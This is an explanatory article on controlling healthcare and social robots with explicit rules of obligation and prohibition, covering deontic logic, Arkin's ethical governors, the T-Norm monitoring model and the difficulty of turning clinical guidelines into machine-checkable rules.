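# Controlling Social and Healthcare Robots with Rules of Obligation and Prohibition

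## Care robots, and what obligation and prohibition mean

A care robot helps a patient, an older person or a person with a disability with some part of treatment or daily life. Many care robots are also social robots, which talk, gesture and react to the people around them. Engineers have given some of these machines explicit rules of conduct, kept separate from the rest of the software in a form that a therapist or a lawyer can read. Each rule states what must or must not happen in a given situation. The rules come from treatment manuals, statutes, professional codes and the advice of clinicians.

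Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech roboticist who started much of this work, gave one reason for using explicit rules in a Robohub interview, *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017). Software that reasons from stated obligations and prohibitions can explain its decisions to a person afterwards. He thought neural networks might give good results without offering such an explanation. Using explicit rules, however, requires someone to turn guidance meant for people into conditions that a machine can test.

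### The robots and their tasks

Parkinson's disease weakens control of the muscles, including those of the face, so a patient's face can go blank whatever the patient feels. Clinicians call this facial masking. Caregivers misread the blank face, and Arkin, in *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators*, described the result as a loss of dignity for the patient and a decline in care. In 2015 Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator*, proposed a therapy mediator, a robot that sits in on the session and intervenes when, for example, the patient begins to shout or gets up to leave. They suggested testing the robot while patient and caregiver sort the week's medication together.

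In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) developed a humanoid exercise coach for a rehabilitation centre whose patients have diabetes and follow a strict programme of diet and training. The robot counts repetitions through its camera. When the patient stops exercising, it allows a minute's rest and then shows the next exercise. The patient's smartwatch supplies heart rate and glucose trends.

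*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a home robot that reminds a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments about meals. From the scheduled mealtime, the robot has ten minutes to give the reminder, but it postpones it if the user is doing something that the robot should not interrupt. This is a good model for other reminders, such as those for medication.

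Dressing assistants do heavier physical work. The robot in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) guides a sleeve up the user's left arm, past the wrist and elbow to the shoulder, and uses camera and force readings to correct its path. The user can tell it to slow down or stop. Rules about what to say and when suit robots that mediate, coach or give reminders, but dressing depends far more on continuous control of force. That makes it a useful test of where norms are no longer suitable.

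### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic is the logic of duty and permission. Georg Henrik von Wright gave it its modern symbolic form in 1951, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), much of the basic scheme has medieval Islamic and European roots.

An obligation is a norm that something must be the case or must be done. For example, a care robot might have to remind a patient about a tablet due at eight in the morning. A prohibition is a norm that something must not be the case or must not be done. The same robot might be forbidden to tell visitors what the tablet is for. A permission allows an action without requiring it, such as repeating the reminder at 8:15.

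All of these norms have the robot as their addressee, the person or machine whose conduct a norm governs. "The patient must take the tablet" is addressed to the patient instead, and is much more questionable, since an adult who understands the consequences can normally refuse a medicine. The designers therefore made an ethical choice when they addressed the norms to the robot, before expressing any of them in logic.

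Logicians write O p for "it is obligatory that p", F p for "it is forbidden that p" and P p for "it is permitted that p". The letter p stands for any statement, such as "the robot reminds the patient at eight", and the sign ¬ means "not". Obligation is enough to define the other two:

- F p means the same as O ¬p.
- P p means the same as ¬O ¬p.

Prohibition and permission can both be defined in terms of obligation. If the robot is forbidden to name the tablet in front of visitors, it is obliged not to name it in front of them. A second reminder is permitted if the robot has no obligation to withhold it. Obligation can also be defined in terms of permission. O p is equivalent to ¬P ¬p, so a robot that must give the reminder is not permitted to omit it.

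Whether a rule is called an "obligation" or a "prohibition" is therefore partly a matter of wording. Shim and Arkin oblige the patient to stay until the end of the session and prohibit the patient from being too quiet. They could instead have prohibited leaving early and obliged the patient to talk.

In ordinary speech, "the robot may repeat the reminder" suggests that it may also choose not to. Logical permission, P, is weaker, because whatever is obligatory is also permitted. P therefore covers the eight o'clock reminder, which the robot must give. Logicians call the everyday sense "optional", meaning that neither p nor ¬p is obligatory. If no rule mentions visitors, the robot may tell them about the tablet only if the engineers treat their list of rules as complete, so that anything not forbidden is permitted. This convention gives a care robot many permissions that nobody considered.

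The standard scheme also assumes that duties never conflict, so O p and O ¬p cannot both hold. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum remarked in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems* that duties plainly do conflict in daily life. Rule languages for robots handle many of these conflicts with "unless" clauses, and *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives those clauses an exact logical form.

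### Broken norms and hard limits

Suppose the robot is obliged to give a reminder at eight o'clock, but its battery is flat and it gives none. If p means that the robot gives the reminder, then O p (p is obligatory) and ¬p are both true. This is not a contradiction, which would require both p and ¬p. Obligation differs here from necessity, since whatever is necessarily true is true. But p does not follow from O p because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "impermissible things do happen".

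Logicians make this exact with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. A world is acceptable from the standpoint of the actual world if everything obligatory in the actual world holds in it. O p is true if p holds in every acceptable world. The patient gets the reminder in every acceptable world, so the actual world, where a flat battery prevents the reminder, is not one of them. The standard system requires at least one acceptable world. This rules out conflicting duties, since p and ¬p cannot both hold in the same world.

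Furbach and Schon (2014), in *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, considered a card with a letter on one side and either a 4 or a 7 on the other. Their norm was that a card with an A ought to have a 4 on the back. Given a card that shows an A, their procedure yields two consistent possibilities: a 4 on the back, which keeps the norm, and a 7, which breaks it. If the rule were a plain "if A, then 4", a 7 would contradict it and be ruled out. A reminder robot with its duties written in that plain form could not consistently represent a missed reminder.

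Meyer and colleagues distinguished between hard and soft constraints in databases. A hard constraint is that a person's age never decreases, so the designers of a personnel database should make it impossible to record a decrease. A soft constraint is that a library book is due back in three weeks. The library does not control the borrower, so its system has to be able to record a book as overdue. Meyer and colleagues added a marker that becomes true when the borrower fails to return the book, and derived from it a further duty to pay a two-dollar fine. A reminder robot can follow the same pattern, with a duty to tell the nurse if it misses the eight o'clock reminder. Standard deontic logic handles duties that arise from the breach of other duties poorly, but care robots can hardly do without them.

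Physical limits don't need norms. An arm 80 centimetres long cannot reach a metre, so nobody has to forbid it. Numerical safety limits are closer to norms. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023) sets one for a robot that pulls a sleeve over a person's arm: the force f on the body must stay below a threshold τ at every time step, or f_t < τ for all t from 1 to T, where T is the length of the task. Unlike a physical limit, this one can be exceeded by a real robot. But the inequality is a target for the controller and doesn't specify what should happen after a breach. Whether a limit works as a norm depends more on how the system treats a breach than on whether the rule contains the word "must". This limit would begin to work as a norm if it came with a response to a breach, such as stopping the pull, asking whether the arm hurts, or calling a nurse.

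A norm also differs from an ordinary program instruction because it is a standard that the software can check events against, including events the software did not cause. An instruction such as "At 08:00, play the reminder" is a command that the computer carries out or fails to carry out. No record remains of what ought to have happened unless the programmer adds one.

Because norms allow for their own violation, norms alone are a poor safeguard against serious harm. A dressing robot that might crush an arm would be unacceptable even if it reported the injury. De Sanctis and colleagues made a similar distinction for their exercise coach. Its ethical rules cover a patient who tires or feels unwell during the exercises, but in their view severe physical problems belong in the robot's basic mission logic. Norms are better suited to the conduct of patients and caregivers. The robot cannot control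 these people, so an engineer can do little more than write a norm and a response to its breach.

### The governor

A governor is a software component that checks a situation or planned action against rules and then permits, blocks or triggers behaviour. The name goes back to James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe bounds. In a robot, information usually passes from sensing through planning to acting, and Arkin described his original governor to Robohub as a "bolt on" component at the end of this chain. The planner or controller proposes an action, and the governor checks it against the rules and the sensor data before any command reaches the motors. The rest of the robot can stay largely unchanged, and an inspector has one place to look. However, if the governor receives false information from the sensors, it will reach the wrong answer even though it applies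 its rules correctly.

The idea began with weapons. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, presented a prototype governor that restricted lethal force to what the laws of war and the rules of engagement allow. They tested it on a simulated unmanned aircraft. When the aircraft's controller proposed an attack, the governor first checked the prohibitions and blocked the attack if any applied. If none did, it still withheld permission unless an obligation required force, in which case it went on to check for collateral damage. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it had authority to attack. The governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, and a prohibition covered such places.

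The system's rules determined one yes-or-no variable, permission to fire. Arkin told Robohub that his group never meant the system for the field, that it encoded only the laws relevant to narrow situations, and that nobody could yet capture all of human morality or all the laws of war. But Arkin, Ulam and Wagner had already named eldercare and robot nannies, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), among the areas where robots would have to keep to moral standards.

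Shim and Arkin's intervening ethical governor of 2015 adapts the military governor to care. It keeps the division between one part that turns sensor data into true-or-false statements and another that applies the rules, but the rules come from clinical manuals instead of the laws of war. The larger change is that the governor decides whether the robot must step in, rather than whether it may act. The military governor evaluated an action that the robot proposed, while the care governor can work without one by checking what the patient and the caregiver are doing in the therapy session.

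The norm against shouting applies to the patient, but when the patient breaks it, the robot has a duty to respond, much as a borrower must pay when a book is overdue. The safe choice also changes with a care robot. When it was unclear whether an armed aircraft should fire, the cautious choice was to hold fire. But a robot mediator that stays silent while a patient loses composure may have failed at its only purpose, and speaking up clumsily can also do harm. The Parkinson's specialist who reviewed Shim and Arkin's rules warned them that the robot's interventions must not blame the patient.

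A yes-or-no variable cannot specify what a robot should say or do when it has to step in. Shim and Arkin therefore replaced the military constraints with if-then rules and gave each rule an extra field, a response output that leads to an intervention.

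## The parts of a rule

In the 2015 governor, a rule is a record with seven fields. Shim and Arkin took all of them except the response output from the military governor. Here they are for the rule against yelling:

| Field | What it holds | Entry in the yelling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Obligation or prohibition | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Two guides to handling anger and a treatment manual |
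| Activity | Whether the rule is switched on | True |
| Brief description | A one-line summary | "The patient is yelling now." |
| Full description | A longer explanation | Yelling is a sign of excess emotion, especially anger, and calls for intervention |
| Logical form | A formula that the robot evaluates as true or false | `PatientVoiceOverThreshold AND YellingOverTimeThreshold` |
| Response output | The signal that leads to an intervention | g1 |

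Only the activity, logical form and response output affect what the robot does. The other fields are for people to read. In the military governor, they helped explain to the operator why the system had blocked a strike. A therapist could similarly use the care robot's origin field to find the manual an intervention is based on.

The software does not ensure that a rule's descriptions match its formula, and in places they disagree. The full description of the interrupting rule concerns a patient who interrupts "excessively", but the formula becomes true after a single interruption. The brief description of the safety rule mentions only the patient's safety, but the formula also covers the caregiver's. A therapist who checked only the English text would therefore approve slightly different rules from the ones the robot applies.

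### The six rules

Shim and Arkin wrote four prohibitions and two obligations:

| Rule | Type | Logical form | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelling | Prohibition | `PatientVoiceOverThreshold AND YellingOverTimeThreshold` | The patient's voice is too loud and has been for too long |
| Foul words | Prohibition | `SentenceHasFoulWords AND #ofFoulWordsOverThreshold` | The patient has used foul words, and too many of them |
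| Interrupting | Prohibition | `PatientSpeechOverlappedCaregiverSpeech AND PatientSpeechNotInBackchannel` | The patient talks over the caregiver and says more than "uh-huh" or "I see" |
| Too quiet | Prohibition | `PatientVoiceUnderThreshold AND QuietTimeOverThreshold` | The patient has been silent for too long |
| Stay seated | Obligation | `PatientUndetectedInSeat AND TimeToAbsentOverThreshold` | The patient has been out of the seat for too long |
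| Safety | Obligation | `PatientInPotentialRisk OR CaregiverInPotentialRisk` | The patient or the caregiver may be at risk |

The formulas belong to propositional logic, the simplest kind, in which words such as AND and OR join whole statements. There are twelve statements, and each occurs in one rule. This makes the rules easy to read and quick to evaluate. But propositional logic has no variables for people or times. The robot cannot apply the yelling formula to the caregiver, because "patient" is part of the statement's name. A formula also cannot refer to the moment when a silence began, so other software has to time the silence and pass on a single true-or-false result.

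### Switched on, applicable and broken

The activity field turns a rule on or off, and the governor ignores any rule that is off. In the military governor, this let people select the rules of engagement that mattered for a given mission. In the care governor, all six rules are on.

A rule's activation condition is the set of facts that must hold for the rule to apply. For example, the rule that a patient must stay seated applies only during a therapy session. The violation condition is the set of facts under which an applicable rule counts as broken. The patient breaks the stay-seated rule by being out of the seat for too long during the session.

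Suppose an engineer switches on the stay-seated rule on Monday. The rule starts to apply at 10:00 on Tuesday, when the session begins. At 10:20 the patient walks out and does not come back, and a little later the absence exceeds the time limit, which breaks the rule. The session ends at 11:00 and the rule stops applying, although it is still switched on.

Shim and Arkin call a rule "active" when its switch is on, but they also describe rules that have fired as "determined to be active", so the two states are easy to confuse.

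Their record has no field for the activation condition. The stay-seated formula doesn't mention the session either, so taken literally it is true of an empty room at night. Presumably someone starts the governor at the beginning of each session and stops it at the end. In that case the activation condition exists only as the operator's habit, and an inspector who read the rules would not find it.

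### What the obligation label does

Shim and Arkin chose to have a rule's logical form store the facts that break the rule rather than what the rule requires. The stay-seated formula is true when the patient is missing from the seat. If the formula expressed the duty, it would be true when the patient was seated, and the governor would have to react when it became false.

As it is, all six rules fire when their formulas are true. A prohibition F p is broken when p is true, so its record stores p. An obligation O q is broken when q is false, so its record stores ¬q. If v stands for whatever formula is stored, the governor's test is the same for every rule:

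*The rule fires if it is switched on and v is true.*

This test does not use the rule's type. An engineer could relabel the yelling rule as an obligation, or swap all six labels, and the robot would behave exactly as before.

The label did matter in the military governor, where a prohibition blocked an attack if its formula was true, while an obligation with a true formula helped to permit one. The prohibition that protected the cemetery had the formula `TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`. This formula is closer to an activation condition, because the breach would have been the attack itself.

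When Shim and Arkin adapted the record for care, they kept the label and the field name but changed the formula to hold a violation condition. Using a single test for all rules is acceptable and simpler to inspect, but someone who knew the military version could easily read the two obligations backwards and take "patient undetected in seat" as the robot's goal.

The single test also loses some information. Let a stand for the activation condition and b for the conduct that the rule is meant to prevent. There are then three possible situations:

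- If a and b are both true, someone has broken the rule.
- If a is true and b is false, the rule applies and nobody has broken it.
- If a is false, the rule does not apply.

The 2015 formula is either true or false, so it cannot distinguish a patient who stays for the whole session from one who has no session that day. In both cases the robot detects no breach. This is enough for the robot to decide when to intervene, but not to tell a therapist how well the patient is coping with the sessions.

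### Who has the duties

The record has no field for the addressee either, so readers have to infer whom each rule binds. Five of the six rules bind the patient, who must not yell, swear, interrupt or go quiet, and must stay in the seat. The sixth is an obligation to maintain safety during therapy, but its full description doesn't specify whose obligation it is.

None of the rules governs how the caregiver treats the patient. The caregiver appears in only two of the twelve statements, once as the person being interrupted and once as a person at risk. If a caregiver talks over and then shouts at a patient who is slow to answer, no rule fires. But if the patient shouts back for long enough, the yelling rule fires and the robot intervenes with the patient.

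This is an odd result for a project that set out to protect patients from stigma, which Pettinati, Arkin and Shim traced to the caregivers' own biases. Shim and Arkin wanted the robot to step in when anyone's dignity was threatened. Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, likewise describes the governor as a way to detect when patients or caregivers cross ethical boundaries.

This is partly because the robot had another component for the caregiver's side. According to the project page, an "ethical adaptor" compares the patient's shame with the caregiver's empathy, and the robot responds with body movements if the empathy falls short. The governor was for more extreme situations. Another reason is that much of the advice in the clinical manuals is about how staff should handle a difficult patient. But a caregiver shouting at a patient is also an extreme situation, so the governor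 should cover it.

Arkin's laboratory later gave the caregiver's conduct much more weight. Pettinati and Arkin (2018), in *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, treated the caregiver as the more powerful of the two, because patients have to trust the caregiver with their physical wellbeing. They listed six problem states in the relationship, and three of these concern the caregiver:

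- The caregiver is inattentive or aggressive towards the patient.
- The caregiver expresses positive feelings inappropriately.
- The caregiver doesn't respond to the patient's negative feelings.

In Pettinati and Arkin's model, the robot should encourage empathy if the caregiver looks away or raises their voice. They had not validated the model when they published it, so it is not evidence that such interventions work. But the 2015 design already included microphones for both people, and a rule against the caregiver shouting would have needed little more than a copy of the patient's rule with new statement names, so technical difficulty does not explain why the rule is missing.

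The robot also has a duty to intervene, but no rule states it. The duty exists only in how the program runs. When a formula is true, the program produces a response output, which leads to an intervention. If the loudspeaker fails and the robot stays silent, it has not broken any of its six rules.

The full descriptions of the yelling, foul words and interrupting rules come closest to stating this duty. They call for "the caregiver or the robot mediator" to control the patient's anger. On a literal reading, the robot may stay quiet if the caregiver is already calming the patient down. But none of the twelve statements records whether the caregiver is doing so, and the robot may talk over a caregiver who has the situation under control.

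### The stay-seated rule in full

Writing out the missing parts of the stay-seated rule gives two norms, one for the patient and one for the robot. The ten-second limit is only an example.

| | Patient's norm | Robot's norm |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The patient | The robot |
| Activation condition | The session is in progress | The patient has broken the stay-seated norm |
| Duty | Stay in the seat | Invite the patient back within ten seconds |
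| Violation condition | The session is in progress and the patient has been out of the seat for too long | Ten seconds have passed without an invitation |

The patient's violation condition is now `SessionInProgress AND PatientUndetectedInSeat AND TimeToAbsentOverThreshold`, of which only the first statement is new. The robot's norm is entirely new, and an inspector can check the robot's behavior against it. If the robot says nothing for ten seconds, the log will record a breach by the robot as well as one by the patient.

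Once the norms are separate, a designer can also drop the patient's. The robot's activation condition would then be the long absence itself rather than a breach. The robot would still invite the patient back at the same moment and in the same words, but the log would no longer list the patient as having broken a rule. This version seems better because an adult can normally walk out of a therapy session, just as they can refuse a medicine. Shim and Arkin, in their full description, state that patients have an obligation to stay until the end. The robot can also more easily avoid blaming the patient, as the specialist advised, if its software does not treat the patient as at fault.

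### The T-Norm model

Duties with an addressee, a starting event and a deadline are the subject of the T-Norm model, which Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021), in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*, designed for people and software in general. One of their examples is a traffic rule from Milan. Anyone who enters the limited-traffic area between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. must pay six euros within 24 hours. The software handles it in four steps:

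1. A car enters the area. This is the activation event, and the software works out the deadline from the time of entry.
2. The software creates a "deontic relation", a record of one particular duty. It names the owner of the car as the debtor, which is T-Norm's word for the addressee.
3. If a payment arrives before the deadline, the software records that the owner has fulfilled the duty.
4. If the deadline passes first, it records a violation.

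Every entry creates a new record, so an owner whose car enters on three different days has three duties, each with its own deadline. A robot that gives a reminder three times a day likewise needs a separate duty for each reminder, because the evening reminder does not make up for a missed one in the morning.

The robot's part of the stay-seated rule fits this pattern well:

```
ON     the patient's absence passes the limit during a session
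THEN   set the deadline to ten seconds from now
       create a duty with the robot as debtor
       ON     the robot invites the patient back BEFORE the deadline
       THEN   the robot has fulfilled the duty
       ELSE   the robot has violated the duty
```

The Milan rule uses separate variables for the person who pays and the owner of the car, so a friend can pay and the owner's duty is still fulfilled. Separate variables would also help when a caregiver is already dealing with the problem. If the third line from the end read "the robot or the caregiver invites the patient back", the caregiver's invitation would fulfill the robot's duty, and the robot could stay quiet.

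T-Norm has no field for the type of a norm. Instead, the person who writes the norm decides what follows when someone performs the action:

| | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| The action happens in time | Fulfilled | Violated |
| Time runs out without the action | Violated | Fulfilled |

The 2015 governor labels rules as obligations or prohibitions but evaluates both the same way. T-Norm evaluates the two differently, without using a label. Its test reverses two of Shim and Arkin's labels. The stay-seated "obligation" becomes a prohibition because the patient violates it by getting up, and the "prohibition" on being too quiet becomes an obligation because the patient violates it by letting time run out.

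Fornara and colleagues argued that, for actions with time limits, it is inadequate to treat a prohibition as an obligation not to act. Their example is a rule that Italian libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its release. A single payment fulfils a duty to pay, but refusing to lend the DVD one afternoon does not fulfil the prohibition, which requires two whole years without a loan. The prohibition is still logically equivalent to an obligation not to lend if "not lending" covers the entire two years. But this is not an action that happens at some moment, so software that needs an event to mark the norm as fulfilled can use only the end of the period. Similarly, if a robot must not name a patient's tablets during a visit, the prohibition can be marked as fulfilled only when the visit ends.

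T-Norm also describes events in more detail than propositional logic allows. It uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them. Since playing an audio file is a way of using it, a ban on using the file also covers playing it. In the same way, a care robot's ban on disclosing a diagnosis could cover reading the patient's chart aloud, if someone has entered that as a form of disclosure.

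Software that reasons with such ontologies treats a missing fact as unknown, not false. If no reminder is recorded, it cannot conclude that the robot gave none. Fornara and colleagues therefore combined ontology reasoning with ordinary if-then rules. Each norm becomes three rules, one each for the activation event, the action and the deadline. With the deadline rule, the software can conclude that the action did not happen in time. They tested the approach in a Java prototype, but translated the norms into its rule language by hand.

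The model has two limits that matter for care. Its activation condition has to be an event, such as the start of a session, and cannot be a state, such as the session being in progress. Because an event happens at a definite time, the software can calculate a deadline from it. The record that the event creates is also permanent. If the start of the morning round creates a duty to remind a patient about a tablet and the doctor then cancels the tablet, the duty remains unless the engineers have written an exception. *How to Formalize Different Types of Norms in Multi-agent Systems* (Roshankish and Fornara, 2024) recommends OWL-POLAR, another norm language, for duties that depend on a state. Its norms lapse when the state ends, but it cannot express deadlines that the software calculates at run time.

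T-Norm is also limited because it was built for monitoring. Fornara and colleagues left sanctions and rewards for future work, so the model has no equivalent of the 2015 governor's response output. An engineer who wants the robot to respond to a breach has to write a second norm for the robot, as in the stay-seated example above.

### How the choice of form affects computing cost

Roshankish and Fornara considered a school rule that pupils must be back in their classrooms within five minutes of the bell. The rule applies to all pupils without naming any, so T-Norm creates one general record that can produce many fulfilments and violations. If the rule is written as an obligation, it produces a fulfilment for every pupil who returns in time and a violation for every pupil who doesn't. They suggested instead prohibiting pupils from remaining in the courtyard once five minutes have passed. The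 software then produces results only for pupils who are still outside, so a school of 300 with six stragglers would have six results instead of 300.

The prohibition is easier to check, but it is not equivalent to the obligation. A pupil who slips out through the school gate breaks the obligation but not the prohibition. The same thing could happen in a care home where a robot has to bring each of forty residents a glass of water by ten o'clock. It would be easier to check a rule that no full glass may remain on the robot's tray after ten, since the robot would only have to look at the tray once. But if the robot gives one resident two glasses, the tray will be empty even though another resident has had no water.

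The prohibition also produces no record of the residents who got a glass. Roshankish and Fornara recommended the prohibition, which uses fewer resources, for someone interested only in violations. Nurses often also need to know what went right, because they have to show that each patient received the care they were due. In that case the obligation is worth the extra resources.

Activation conditions also take computation to monitor. Roshankish and Fornara discussed a rule against dropping litter in a park when there is a bin within 50 metres. If being near a bin is the activation condition, the software must track how far everyone is from the nearest bin. If it is part of the forbidden act, the software needs to check the distance only when someone drops litter. This takes less computation and catches the same offences, but it can't tell people whether the rule applies to them before they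 act.

The 2015 formulas take the simpler approach of describing only the breach. With one patient, one caregiver and six short formulas, though, this makes little difference. An explicit activation condition would have added one true-or-false statement, which the robot could have used to plan ahead. For example, if the stay-seated rule still had forty minutes to run, the robot could suggest a break before the patient got up to leave.

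## Turning clinical guidance into rules

The origin field of each 2015 rule lists the documents it is based on. None of these documents was written for robots or has Parkinson's disease in its title.

### Where the six rules came from

| Rules | Sources | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|
| Yelling, foul words, interrupting | A 2006 manual on intensive outpatient treatment for substance abuse | Staff in addiction programmes |
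| | The American Psychological Association's web page on controlling anger | People who get angry |
| | A liability insurer's advice on angry patients | Health workers |
| Too quiet, stay seated | Two chapters by Linda Tickle-Degnen on rapport between therapist and patient | Researchers and occupational therapists |
| Safety | The substance-abuse manual and the rapport chapters | As above |

According to Shim and Arkin, the substance-abuse manual treats yelling, foul language and interrupting as signs of excess emotion. They turned each sign into a prohibition. This is a large step, because identifying a behavior as a sign of a problem doesn't by itself justify forbidding it.

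This step also changed who the guidance applied to. The advice Shim and Arkin took from the other two anger sources was for caregivers to keep looking for signs of anger, show empathy, and remain calm and professional. The 2015 rules prohibit the patient from shouting and don't require anybody to stay calm, whereas a direct translation would oblige the caregiver, or a robot standing in for one, to stay calm when a patient shouts.

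The manual advises staff to tell an angry patient which behaviour is inappropriate, that it is not allowed, and what will happen if it continues. An addiction programme can enforce this, for example by suspending the patient. A robot that helps two people sort tablets cannot impose consequences, and it shouldn't be able to. Parkinson's disease also often makes the voice soft and the speech slow, so a silence that would suggest reluctance in another patient may have a physical cause.

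Shim and Arkin chose these six rules partly because a robot could detect the behaviour each one covers. They left out subtler signals, such as a slight change in the nuance of a sentence, until the technology improved. The rule set therefore depends on both what the sensors could detect and what the clinical authors thought important.

### What the expert changed

An occupational therapy expert on Parkinson's disease reviewed the rules and made three main comments, which Shim and Arkin used to revise them:

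- The safety rule should take priority over all the others.
- The robot's interventions should not blame the patient, even though they came from clinical manuals.
- The patient's diagnosis and personal history matter more in Parkinson's disease and should be part of the rules.

The second comment removed most of what the substance-abuse manual had contributed to the robot's speech. After the review, one of the lines for an angry patient was "Let's calm down now." The robot has two lines for this situation, and it doesn't tell the patient that the behaviour is not allowed or mention consequences in either of them. But the origin field of the yelling rule still lists the manual and not the expert. A therapist who looked up the source would find advice that the robot no longer follows. The field also has no page numbers. It would be more useful if it listed the exact passage, the reviewer and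 the reason for each change.

The third comment had a narrower effect. Shim and Arkin describe using patient history only for the safety rule. When the system starts, someone reviews the patient's records and enters known risks, such as a past emergency or a doctor's warning. The other five formulas do not include this information, so a note that the patient has always been quiet would not affect the rule against being too quiet.

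One reviewer is a weak basis for rules about people's dignity. Shim and Arkin also planned to show videos of the robot to focus groups of patients and caregivers, and expected to add and delete rules as a result. Four experts later reviewed the rules for the rehabilitation centre's exercise coach.

### The duty to stay

The stay-seated rule has the weakest link to its source. As Shim and Arkin summarise them, the rapport chapters describe three parts of good rapport: mutual attention, a positive bond, and flexible coordination between the two people. None of these is a duty to remain in the room. The robot has good reason to notice when a patient walks out, because leaving may show that the bond has failed, but the obligation to stay seems to have come from the engineers.

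It also conflicts with the right to stop treatment. For *Development of an ethical framework for the use of social robots* (2025), Ware, Rigaud and colleagues interviewed 20 professionals who had used social robots with older people in and around Paris. The researchers distinguished consent, a formal agreement that requires understanding, from assent, a continuing willingness that staff can read from behaviour when a person with dementia cannot consent. They recommended that staff treat any sign of withdrawal, distress or disengagement as a refusal to continue, and adjust or stop the session.

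Leaving the room is one of the clearest signs of withdrawal. Ware and colleagues' recommendation treats it as a reason to stop or change the session, but the 2015 rule treats it as a violation, and the robot tries to bring the patient back. The rule against being too quiet has the same problem, since silence can also be a sign of disengagement.

Ware and colleagues' recommendation concerns robot sessions for people with dementia, whereas Shim and Arkin's patients have early-stage Parkinson's disease and can usually speak for themselves. This strengthens the case against the duty to stay, because a robot can ask them. Staff in other robot projects have raised the same issue. In *What helps, what hinders?*, focus groups on a robot for dementia group therapy discussed voluntary participation and respect for people who refuse the robot.

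The robot can respect the right to stop and still ask what the patient wants. When a person refused the robot, some of the professionals in Paris offered it again later, but they did not insist if the person kept refusing. A patient may also have left the seat because they were stiff or needed the toilet. A better rule would oblige the robot to ask once whether the patient wants to continue, take a break or stop. If the patient wants to stop, the robot would have to tell the therapist and would be forbidden to ask again during that session.

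### "Must", "should" and "may"

Even guidance written for the right patients is hard to turn into rules, because it uses words that fall between obligation and permission. *How "Should" We Write Guideline Recommendations?* (Lomotan, Michel and colleagues, 2010) surveyed people in health services about how strong an obligation such words convey. Of the 445 respondents, 57% had helped to develop guidelines and 30% provided care, so the results do not reflect the views of practising clinicians alone.

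| Word | Median rating |
|---|---|
| "Must" | 100 |
| "Should", "is indicated" and other terms | In between |
| "May" | 37 |
| "May consider" | 33 |

People largely agreed about "must", where the middle half of the ratings spanned only five points. Intermediate words such as "should" had wide, overlapping ranges. Encoding "should" as an obligation therefore makes it stronger than many readers think was intended, while encoding it as a permission makes it too weak.

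"May" is also hard to turn into a rule. In deontic logic, a permission gives no reason to act, but the rating of 37 for "may" suggests that readers take it in a guideline as a mild recommendation. If a guideline states that staff may offer a second reminder, a robot that never offers one complies with the permission but probably not with what the guideline's writers meant.

Positive or negative wording also matters to readers, although the two forms are logically equivalent. In a German survey, guideline developers more often rated negative recommendations as more binding than the matching positive ones. An engineer who rewrites "staff should stay with the patient" as "staff should not leave the patient" may therefore change how strictly people read it.

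Many guideline groups grade the strength of their recommendations separately from the wording. In the widely used GRADE system, a recommendation is either strong or conditional. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* explains the difference in terms of what patients would choose. All but a small proportion of people would want a strongly recommended treatment. The majority would also want a conditionally recommended one, but many would not, and clinicians have to help each patient choose.

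A recommendation's grade is more informative to an engineer than its verb. A conditional recommendation to exercise in the morning could become a duty for the robot to ask which time the patient prefers, but it should not become a duty to make the patient exercise in the morning. A strong recommendation could become a duty to offer the exercise every morning. Some patients will still decline, so the robot's duty should end with the offer.

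*Developing and wording guideline recommendations*, a chapter of the manual of NICE, England's guideline body, says that a recommendation has to be clear on its own because many users have no time to read the full document. Clarity matters even more for a robot, because it has only the formula that somebody wrote, whereas a nurse who finds a recommendation odd can look up the evidence.

### Guidelines for computers

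For decades, medical informatics researchers have built computer-interpretable guidelines, which are clinical guidelines encoded as conditions and steps so that software can apply them to a patient's record. Two of the difficulties in this work also arise with care robots.

One problem is vagueness. A Canadian diabetes recommendation from 2013 applied when "glycemic control is not being achieved", but did not define adequate control. Two doctors could reasonably disagree about whether a patient met this condition. Software needs a specific number, and choosing it is a clinical decision, so a clinician rather than a programmer should make the choice and sign it.

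Some guideline developers now try to remove vagueness before publication. They use software that turns a draft recommendation into an if-then rule, suggests a verb that matches the recommendation's strength and limits the use of "consider". This helps with new guidelines, but robot developers often have to start from older ones.

The other difficulty is that guidelines usually cover one disease, while many patients have several. Suppose a patient has had a minor stroke and also has a stomach ulcer. The usual advice is to take aspirin after the stroke but to avoid it with the ulcer. Each rule is sensible on its own, but a robot that has only the stroke rule will remind the patient to take a drug that could cause bleeding. A robot that has both rules will have a conflict it isn't qualified to settle.

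This also matters for the 2015 robot's patients. Wilson, Tickle-Degnen and Scheutz noted in *Designing a Social Robot to Assist in Medication Sorting* that people with Parkinson's disease often have complicated dosing schedules and may need drugs for other illnesses. It is safest for a doctor to reconcile the guidelines and write a single prescription. The robot's rules should then refer to that prescription rather than the guidelines.

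### From a principle to a rule

In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that starts from general principles instead of treatment manuals. It produces SLEEC rules, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers work through its five stages together. The main example is a robot that helps a person dress at home and can also open the curtains.

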